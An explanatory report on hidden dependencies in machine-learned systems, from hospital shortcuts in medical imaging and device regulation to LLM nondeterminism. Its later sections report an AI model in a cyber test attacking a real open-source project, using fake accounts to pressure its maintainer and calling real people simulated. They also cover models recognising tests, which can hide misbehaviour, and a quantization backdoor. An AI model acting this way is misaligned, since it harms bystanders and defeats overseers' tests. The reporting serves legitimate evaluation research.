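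They demonstrated this with ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights for the final stage of training. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type. Only 287 images came from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test that allowed for this suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation (*p* = 0.007).

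The usual held-out test cannot distinguish between such models. D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check specific behaviour the application needs, such as working with a new camera. Their result also means that retraining a model on the same data can change its weaknesses, so each trained version needs its own stress tests.

### Current models at new sites

Many newer systems build on *foundation models*, large networks that developers pretrain on broad datasets and then adapt to particular tasks. These models turn each image into a list of numbers, and similar lists should represent similar images.

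de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models that analyse microscope images of tissue. For each of 2,000 image patches from five medical centres, they found the 50 most similar patches and calculated

*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

Only one model, Virchow2, had an *R* above 1, at 1.2. With Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83% of the time. When Phikon-v2's image similarities led to the wrong cancer type, the most similar image of a wrong type came from the same centre as the image being classified in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

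*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 20 models, none of which was fully robust. The analytica-world news report *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the hospital it came from had previously sent almost only healthy ones. Zech and colleagues found the same shortcut in X-rays.

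The drop in performance at a new site varies greatly. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the better network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. On a different set of findings, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because the labels there were more accurate. But AUC measures only how well a network ranks patients, and a working system also needs a threshold for calling a result positive. With the threshold set at NIH, the network detected 42.4% of oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases at NIH but only one of the 121 cases (0.8%) at Stanford, even though it still ranked the Stanford patients well.

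Other tests found larger losses. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) describes a tuberculosis classifier that was nearly perfect on held-out images from its original source but much less accurate on two outside groups of patients. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) tested eight ways of representing brain scans on 17 public datasets. The task was to identify the type of MRI scan, which is much easier than diagnosing a disease. Accuracy was 84% to 97% within a dataset, but six of the eight scored only 44% to 55% on unseen datasets, where guessing would score about 25%.

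### Which remedies helped

Luu and Tuchinov tried four ways of removing all information about the source from a model's representation, to stop the model from relying on it. None of the 32 combinations of method and representation they tested significantly improved performance on new datasets. The differences between scan types varied from one dataset to another, so removing information about the dataset also removed information needed for the task.

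Their results also show that a model can encode the source of an image without relying on it. 3DINO, a model pretrained on scans of many parts of the body, was the best both at identifying the dataset and at handling new ones, where it scored 72%. The two models pretrained on brain scans did not do significantly better than a network with random weights. That untrained network's output was enough to identify the dataset 94% of the time, so much of this information is in the images themselves rather than learned.

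Targeting known differences has worked better. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) further trained ten tissue models to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The models' average score on a robustness index from Kömen and colleagues' work rose from 0.72 to 0.87, with no overall loss on other tasks. After the extra training, one model grouped images from five Dutch centres by whether they contained cancer instead of by centre, as it had before, although none of those centres had supplied images for that training. The researchers work for Waiv, the company that released two of the improved models, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports gains for every model it tested.

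These gains were measured in how the models represent images, not directly in diagnostic errors at new hospitals. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that the effects of staining or scanning outweighed the biology in some samples, even for models that were robust on average. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that tissue foundation models were more robust than older networks. But medium-sized ones did as well as or better than larger ones, so a larger model is not a reliable solution.

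Adding RoentMod's edited chest X-rays to the training data removed the shortcut that the images were designed to expose. Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that better data had helped much more than new network designs. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. This prevents worst-case confounding, but a model can still use the hospital as a cue unless disease rates are also similar across hospitals.

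### Whether a model should know its hospital

Some information about the hospital is medically useful. If a disease is common at a particular hospital, a patient there is more likely to have it, even before anyone looks at the X-ray. In the simplest case,

odds of disease = odds at this hospital × strength of the evidence in the image.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) argues that scanners and hospitals can also be linked to disease severity and referral patterns. Forcing a model to ignore the scanner and hospital may therefore remove a shortcut, useful information or both. On this view, a hospital may do better to test and adjust a model on its own patients than to wait for one that works everywhere. The oedema result supports this, because a threshold chosen with Stanford data could have caught many of the missed cases without changing the network.

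Testing a model on a hospital's own images can miss shortcuts that those images contain. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. A model that relied on the scanner could pass a local test and then fail when the hospital replaced or moved its equipment.

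Local results can also go out of date. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 classifier at one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original data but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year later. Small hospitals may have too few cases for a precise test. In Indiana, the pneumonia network trained on both hospitals detected 38 of 39 cases at the chosen threshold, but its true detection rate could plausibly have been between 86.5% and 99.9%.

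Local validation is therefore useful alongside outside testing but cannot replace it, and hospitals need to repeat it when their equipment or patients change. If knowing the local disease rate improves diagnosis, developers can give the rate to the model as a separate, documented input. Staff can then update it as needed, which they cannot do if the model has inferred the rate from a metal token in the corner of the image.

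## Approval of medical devices with learned or evolved parts

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model relies largely on evidence that the manufacturer prepared for a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of 691 AI devices (96.7%) had used this route by 2023. New types of device can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. The FDA's public list contained 1,430 AI devices on 1 March 2026, according to Youn.

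### Risk, software and electrical safety

Manufacturers in the United States and Europe base much of their evidence on the same international standards, including ISO 14971 for risk management. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer lists the ways a device could cause harm, estimates how likely and severe each would be, reduces the unacceptable risks and assesses what remains. This process can miss a hidden dependency at the first step, because the manufacturer can't estimate a risk it hasn't listed.

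IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, from requirements through design and testing to handling faults after release. It has three safety classes, from A, where a failure could not injure anyone, to C, where it could kill or seriously injure someone. Unlike DO-178C, it does not require developers to measure structural coverage. Its rules on version control still help, because they tie each test result to a particular version of the software.

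IEC 60601-1-2, part of the IEC 60601 series on medical electrical equipment, covers electromagnetic disturbance. Engineers expose the working device to radio fields, static discharges, voltage surges and brief interruptions of the mains supply, and check that it still performs the functions the patient's safety depends on. These tests would probably have exposed Layzell's accidental radios and his oscillators that stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron. Equipment for home use must also work from 5 to 40 °C, which would have ruled out the tone discriminator.

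Tests of a medical device, like those of aircraft, could miss a dependence on one particular chip, but US design rules add a safeguard. As the FDA quoted them in 2025, the rules required "testing of production units under actual or simulated use conditions", so testing only the prototype was not enough. However, the FDA generally doesn't check compliance with its quality rules when it reviews a 510(k) submission.

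Electrical tests also can't be used on software sold without hardware. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices, of which 664 (74%) were software of this kind. For these products, the evidence about hidden dependencies has to come mainly from the data.

### What the FDA wants to know about the data

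The FDA set out its expectations in draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), but has not yet issued the final version. It put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027. Even the final guidance will contain only nonbinding recommendations.

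In the draft, the FDA warns that a model can learn shortcuts, such as features unique to particular scanners or clinical sites. It gives the example of a dataset in which one instrument took all the images of diseased patients. It adds that such a feature is especially hard to find if the test data contain it too.

The FDA therefore recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and that developers have no access to the test data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems may be appropriate. In the pneumonia study, a test at separate sites exposed the shortcut.

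Manufacturers should also break down the results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. Suppose a model detects 95% of cases on scanners from maker A and 60% on scanners from maker B. If 900 of the 1,000 patients with the disease had their scans on A's machines, the overall detection rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

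The breakdown by maker shows a problem that the overall figure hides. If every test site used maker A, the breakdown would have no second row to compare.

Evidence about small subgroups is also weak, because the FDA does not expect studies to include enough patients for a firm conclusion about each subgroup unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. If a model detects 14 of 15 cases at one hospital, its true detection rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to almost 100%.

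Labelling can document some dependencies that would otherwise stay hidden. The FDA wants it to list compatible scanners, acceptable ways of taking the images, and known limitations. A manufacturer that has tested only maker A's machines can use the labelling to limit the product to those machines. The FDA also recommends testing how well the model performs under reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions of use.

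### Monitoring after sale and planned changes

Because hospitals' patients and equipment change, the FDA's draft suggests monitoring for shifts in disease rates, patient characteristics, input data and users' behaviour.

The FDA generally does not require the manufacturer of a 510(k) device to submit a monitoring plan unless the rules for that type of device call for one. The agency can create such a rule when it authorises the first device of a type through De Novo, or make monitoring a condition of premarket approval. All manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. But if a scanner update makes a classifier miss a few more tumours, each miss may look like an ordinary diagnostic error rather than a malfunction and go unreported.

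Changes to the model fall under different rules. A manufacturer may need a new submission for a significant change, but it can avoid this with a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test each one, and how it will control the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without seeking approval each time. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the original guidance to 4 December 2024 and the final version to 18 August 2025. According to the consultancy Innolitics, about 10% of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan, though it cautions that some of its numbers may be slightly off.

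A plan could help remove a dependency, for example by letting a company add images from a new scanner maker and retrain the model. It could also introduce one, because even retraining on the same data can change a model's weaknesses, as the retina experiment showed.

Reusing the same test set makes this harder to notice. Suppose a company retrains a model 20 times, every version has a true detection rate of 90%, and the test set contains 200 patients with the disease. If the versions made independent errors, the best would score about 94% by chance. Real versions share many errors, so the effect would usually be smaller, but the company would still be favouring versions that happen to suit those 200 patients. The FDA wants to know exactly which version a company tested, partly to stop companies from adjusting the model in response to the test results.

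Medical devices that use generative AI may need further rules. In a discussion paper published in August, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### The European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. For devices above class I, an independent *notified body* examines the manufacturer's evidence before the product can carry the CE mark. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher.

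The regulation is stricter than the 510(k) route in requiring every manufacturer to have a plan for surveillance after sale. But that plan need not compare a model's accuracy across scanners or hospitals, so a manufacturer could collect complaints diligently and still miss a gradual loss of accuracy.

When a manufacturer corrects a safety problem with a device already in use, it must send users a *field safety notice*. Ren and colleagues searched the notices published by regulators in 18 European countries, including Switzerland and the UK. They found 179 separate notices about 39 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list.

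The EU's AI Act adds requirements specific to AI. As adopted in 2024, it classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must use data that reflect where and how people will use the system, which could include differences between hospitals. The Act's obligations apply in stages, so the ones a device must meet depend on when the manufacturer puts it on the market.

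### An evolved classifier for Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease often take levodopa, a drug that replaces missing dopamine. Over time it can cause *dyskinesia*, involuntary jerks and spasms. Doctors can reduce dyskinesia by adjusting the dose, but patients often don't notice it and their symptom diaries tend to be inaccurate. *A New Evolutionary Algorithm-Based Home Monitoring Device for Parkinson's Dyskinesia* (Lones, Alty and colleagues, 2017) describes a wearable monitor that detects dyskinesia using a classifier produced by an evolutionary algorithm.

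The researchers used *genetic programming*, which evolves formulas or programs. Sensors on the patient's limbs, head and body measured acceleration 100 times a second. Each candidate formula took 32 consecutive readings, or 0.32 seconds of movement, and combined them using up to 36 simple operations, such as addition, division and taking the larger of two numbers. If *f* is the formula and *a*ₜ is the size of the acceleration at reading *t*, the score for a recording of *L* readings is

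*D* = [sum of *f*(*a*ₜ, …, *a*ₜ₊₃₁) over every starting point *t*] / (*L* − 31).

A one-minute recording has 6,000 readings, so *D* averages the formula's output over 5,969 overlapping windows. A score beyond a chosen threshold counts as dyskinesia. Each search evolved a population of 200 formulas for up to 100 generations, and the researchers ran 50 searches for each type of classifier they compared.

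The first clinical study provided six hours of recordings from each of six patients. Three clinicians graded the dyskinesia from 0 to 4 using video. On recordings held back from training, the best formulas separated severe dyskinesia (grades 3 and 4) from none with an AUC above 0.9.

The researchers then picked the formula with the highest test score, which made that score an unreliable guide to later performance, so they tested the formula on data from a second study, which had 17 patients and different sensors. It still distinguished severe dyskinesia from no dyskinesia well. This is good evidence that the formula did not depend on the first six patients or on quirks of the first set of sensors.

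In both studies, the same clinicians graded the videos, and patients moved around a clinical unit within view of a camera, although the device is meant for homes. The classifier was less accurate when patients walked, because walking resembles dyskinesia in some ways. Everyday activities that rarely happen in a clinic could cause similar errors.

Rotating a sensor on its strap does not change the formula's input, because the formula receives only the size of the acceleration, not its direction. But the formula depends on the sampling rate. At 50 readings a second instead of 100, 32 readings would cover 0.64 seconds instead of 0.32, and the same movement would have a different shape in the data. A software update that changed the rate could therefore cause the classifier to make errors, unless the manufacturer had listed 100 readings a second as a requirement.

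Lones and colleagues also plotted the movements that scored highest. Acceleration typically rose and fell twice, with the second rise and fall shorter than the first. They could not say what this pattern meant physically, but its consistency suggested that it was a real sign of dyskinesia. An auditor can also read a formula of 36 operations in full, which is impossible in practice for a large neural network.

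The researchers reported that they built the classifier into a tool for clinical use and tried it on a new patient for 24 hours. They did not report any regulatory status for the tool, such as a CE mark or FDA clearance, so their work is an example of how to validate an evolved part but not evidence that a regulator has approved one. A comparable product, PDMonitor, is CE-certified in class IIa, according to *Commercial symptom monitoring devices in Parkinson’s disease*. It detects dyskinesia with a decision tree, another kind of machine-learning model.

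The group also evolved a measure of slow movement based on finger tapping. *Objective assessment of bradykinesia in Parkinson’s disease using evolutionary algorithms* (Gao, Smith and colleagues, 2018) assessed it in 107 people with Parkinson's disease, 41 with another tremor disorder and 49 healthy people. This validation was much larger, but it tested a different classifier, so it can't show whether the dyskinesia monitor works in people's homes.

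### How much testing cleared devices have had

Few AI devices have public records showing the kind of testing the FDA now recommends. Of the 691 devices in the benefit-risk study, 127 (18.4%) had public summaries that gave test site locations. Those devices had a median of four sites, so multi-site testing was common among them. A hospital could not tell from the summaries of the other 564 devices whether the test sites resembled its own.

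Of the 305 devices with a stated method of data collection, 252 (82.6%) were tested on existing records, four on both existing and prospective data, and 49 (16.1%) only on *prospective* data, which researchers collect after planning the study. Prospective testing matters because it can include the poor images, interruptions and unusual cases that someone may have removed from an archive.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports similar findings for 903 devices. Half had a reported clinical performance study at approval, and a quarter were explicitly reported to have none. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex, and only a quarter addressed age groups.

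A newer census with a stricter measure, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 devices, or 2.5%, to registered prospective trials. Only three had trials that measured whether patients fared better. The medical reference service epocrates reports that only 27% of the linked trials included any subgroup analysis. It also notes that the census covers only public information, so it misses tests that manufacturers never disclosed.

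Language models could make such surveys easier to repeat. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, an automated system read the public summaries of 130 devices and agreed with human reviewers 82% of the time on the number of test sites and 97% of the time on whether the study was prospective. But neither people nor language models can identify test sites that a summary omits.

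### What recalls reveal

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) had been recalled, in 182 events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. Of all the recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty.

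Ren and colleagues counted recalls up to August 2024 and found a similar pattern, but a less certain link to testing:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rate was three times as high for devices without a clinical study as for those with one. Much of that difference may have causes other than the lack of a study. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for standalone software. When Ren and colleagues modelled a typical device with no reported safety problems, its estimated risk of recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlapped widely.

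Neither study shows that better testing would have prevented the recalls. Companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways. In Ren and colleagues' study, the most common reported problem with the recalled devices concerned how people used them, which a test of the model alone would not reveal.

Recalls are also a poor measure of hidden dependencies, because a company recalls a device only after someone notices a fault. A crash or a measurement that is wrong for every patient is easy to notice, but a classifier that misses more cases at a few hospitals could stay in use for years if nobody compares its results with later diagnoses. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, and some of those may have fixed this kind of problem.

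### Dependencies that could still pass

The table assumes that a manufacturer follows the FDA's draft guidance and uses the 510(k) route.

| What the device depends on | Relevant safeguard | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from radio or mains disturbance | IEC 60601-1-2 tests | Exposed, if the product includes hardware |
| One scanner maker | Results by equipment; a list of compatible scanners | Exposed only if the tests include another maker |
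| One hospital's workflow | Test sites separate from training sites | Could pass if the test sites work the same way |
| A cue that fails only in a small group | Results by subgroup | Could pass if the group has too few patients |
| The current version of another company's software | Monitoring after sale, usually optional | Could pass |

Workflow is easy to overlook because it isn't obvious from the equipment list. Suppose all three test hospitals scan patients only after a doctor suspects a particular disease. A model could do well on these patients and then raise many false alarms at a hospital that scans everyone on arrival. The new hospital might use the same scanner and treat people of similar ages, so a breakdown by equipment and age would not reveal the risk.

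The last row is the hardest to test before approval because the change has not happened yet. A scanner company might update its image processing to make pictures sharper but keep the scanner's model name. The scanner would still match the list on the classifier's label, and the classifier's version number would stay the same. A predetermined change control plan would not apply, because the classifier's manufacturer had changed nothing. That manufacturer might not know that its classifier was receiving different images unless the scanner company, the hospital or a monitoring system alerted it.

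## How far the comparison extends to learned software

If a scanner update makes a classifier less accurate, every hospital using that version of the classifier will get worse results on images from the updated scanner, because the weights are identical. Thompson's tone discriminator got worse when he moved the same design to different silicon. An auditor would therefore have to look for the classifier's hidden dependencies in the images it receives and the discriminator's in the silicon it runs on.

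| Case | What the process rewarded | Where the dependency lay | Does an exact copy behave the same? | Can an engineer inspect the inside? | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone discriminator | Different average voltages for two tones | The chip and its temperature | Not on other silicon | The logic, but not the effect that measures time | Heating, cooling and moving it |
| Accidental radios | A large, steady signal near 25 kHz | Probably radio signals from nearby PCs | Probably not in another room | Mostly | An oscilloscope |
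| Graphics-processor kernels | Speed and correct answers in a test program | The test program | Yes, with the same processor and software | Yes, by reading the code | Outside users and stricter tests |
| Pneumonia classifier | Agreement with labels from two hospitals | Traces of the hospital in the image | Yes | Every number, but few of their meanings | X-rays from other hospitals |
| Language model that recognises tests | Good answers and completed tasks in training | Whether the model treats the situation as a test | Almost | Every number, and the model's written reasoning | Replays, and comparing its reasoning with its actions |

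### What carries over

Most neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error, then adjusts all the weights together. This is far more efficient than an evolutionary algorithm's random changes, but it still measures error only on the training examples. If a metal token in the corner of an X-ray predicts the label as well as a shadow on the lung does, nothing in the calculation makes the network more likely to rely on the shadow than on the token.

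Neither method is therefore guided by what the designer meant. Lehman and colleagues compare evolution to a genie that fulfils a request to the letter but in an unexpected way. They also warn about hindsight bias, since a surprising result often looks predictable once explained. An auditor who reads about the 20-metre lens or the alternating food and poison may conclude that a competent reviewer would have foreseen them, and so trust review too much.

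Learned software, like Thompson's circuit, also contains parts with no apparent role. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when one layer of a language model was disabled, a later layer often compensated for part of the loss. Disabling layers one at a time can therefore make an important layer look unimportant. Thompson avoided this mistake by keeping his earlier clamps in place.

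### What does not carry over

Unlike the tone discriminator, or a network trained on an analogue chip, a network trained on ordinary digital hardware cannot adapt to stray physical effects. It can depend only on what reaches it through its training data, its training program or the numbers it receives in use.

Learned software is easier to audit than an evolved circuit in some respects. A manufacturer can confirm that two copies are identical by comparing their files, and a fault found in one copy exists in all of them. Engineers can record every intermediate number without disturbing the calculation, whereas Thompson and Layzell sometimes broke their circuit by routing a signal to a pin. Engineers can also restart a network from exactly the same state as often as they like, changing one thing each time.

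A drawback of exact copying is that if a hospital buys a second copy of a classifier to check the first, both will make the same mistakes. Two of Thompson's chips, by contrast, might have failed differently.

### Outputs that change with the processor

Language models are a partial exception to exact copying. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a score for every possible next token. Even when the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the same question can produce different answers.

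A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt because rounding can make a long sum depend on the order of addition. A server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change that order. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values just above 16 are 0.125 apart, so a tiny difference earlier in the calculation can move a score by that much. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on the changed text.

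In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly.

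Both birthplaces are correct, so that example is harmless. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports larger effects in models that reason at length before answering. Changing the batch size and the type and number of processors altered one model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. A small accuracy gain in a test report could therefore come from how the model was run rather than from the model itself.

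So a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service, much as the output of Layzell's radios apparently depended on the PCs in the room. But the radios scored well because of the PCs, while rounding does nothing useful for a language model. Rounding disturbs some models more than others, and testers can measure its effect by repeating the test on different hardware.

Someone could still deliberately make a model depend on rounding. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues made models that behaved normally at full precision but maliciously after a standard conversion to less precise weights, which many users apply to save memory. Ordinary training does not select for this behaviour, but the result still supports EASA's demand that companies repeat their tests after converting a network to run on an aircraft's computer.

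### When the test is one of the conditions

Heating a chip to 43 °C shows how it behaves at that temperature, but testing a language model in a simulated company network shows how it would behave in a real one only if the model treats the two alike. If it can tell them apart, its behaviour may depend on whether it is being tested, and that condition is the same in every test.

Engineers have built this dependence on purpose. In 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their full pollution controls only during them. The language models discussed below acquired a similar dependence without anyone writing a rule for it.

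In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave a series of hacking exercises to Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with live internet access and without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

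In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which targets people by tampering with software they use. It submitted malicious code to a real project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Nobody accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the investigation began when security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's systems.

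The exercise was partly at fault. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that some instructions mistakenly prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution, so the model could not have succeeded in those cases without breaking the rules. That helps explain why the model looked for another solution, but not why it went on to deceive a stranger.

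### Replaying the attack

AISI then reran the episode with changes, which is easier to do with software than with silicon. Long tasks can produce more text than a model can handle, so the model periodically replaces its history with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue, with another program simulating responses from the internet. In others they instead asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

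After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it was continuing the task instead, it attacked in every trial, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 trials. Six of the seven models in this experiment, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

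An auditor who relied on interviews with the model would have learned little about how it behaved on the task. The questions and the task gave the model the same facts and differed only in the form of the request. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over well to direct questions and poorly to long, difficult tasks, but they did not have enough information about its training to check.

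The model's reasoning was also biased in one direction. For instance, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. A monitor that reads the reasoning may accept this excuse, and Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for that reason.

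### Did newer models improve, or recognise the test?

AISI built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was, and tested eight models in them. Each model began with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking exercise and could then attack outsiders.

| Model | Trials in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
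| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The two models at the bottom have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. Its good result may depend on the obstacles in these scenarios, such as a check that blocks automated sign-ups. It might attack if the target were easier, and so might a more capable successor.

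Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated it roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour, but in AISI's scenarios Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack more than seven times as often. Some of that gap may arise because Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before it could finish. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the earlier tests left out a condition that matters, perhaps a long task on which every permitted method has failed.

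Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of trials, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer models recognised the test far more often.

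A simple model shows why the score can't settle the matter. Suppose a system misbehaves in a fraction *q* of the situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction *r* of tests. Testers will then observe a misbehaviour rate of

(1 − *r*) × *q*.

If Mythos 5 recognised none of the tests, its true rate, *q*, is the observed 60%. A successor could score 1% either because *q* had fallen to 1% or because it recognised 98.3% of the tests while *q* stayed at 60%. A developer who selects models on this score rewards both changes equally.

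The second explanation requires almost perfect recognition, so it is less likely to be the full explanation. It could easily be part of it, though, and the two explanations have very different consequences outside the laboratory.

Recognising a simulation can bias the result the other way. A model may attack more freely when it treats the people as invented than it would in real use, so the test would overstate the danger. In 89% of trials, GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret. In the July incident, however, Mythos 5's output gave the same excuse, although the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes everything as unreal.

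AISI no longer gives models live internet access as a standard part of these tests. This protects bystanders, but testers must now make a simulated internet realistic enough to go undetected, which is getting harder as models improve at detecting simulations.

### Looking for test recognition inside the model

A model may recognise that it is being tested without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Researchers can look for signs of this in the model's internal numbers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with downloadable weights, from four families, and found that all six distinguished evaluation from ordinary use at some of their layers.

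As with the brain-scan models, a model can encode a distinction without acting on it, so it is more useful to measure whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

Anthropic has begun to measure something close to this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far recognition of the test was present and connected to the model's choices. A score of 6 or more means the recognition was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

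As cheema points out, these figures measure how often recognition mattered, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that notices a test but behaves exactly as it otherwise would poses no problem for the tester. cheema calls this property *evaluation invariance* and argues that developers should aim for it, since they can't expect capable models to stop noticing tests.

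Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". It also treats misalignment that shows up everywhere separately from misalignment that depends on context, which is a hidden dependency. The report acknowledges that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than the company expects.

### A search for a planted objective

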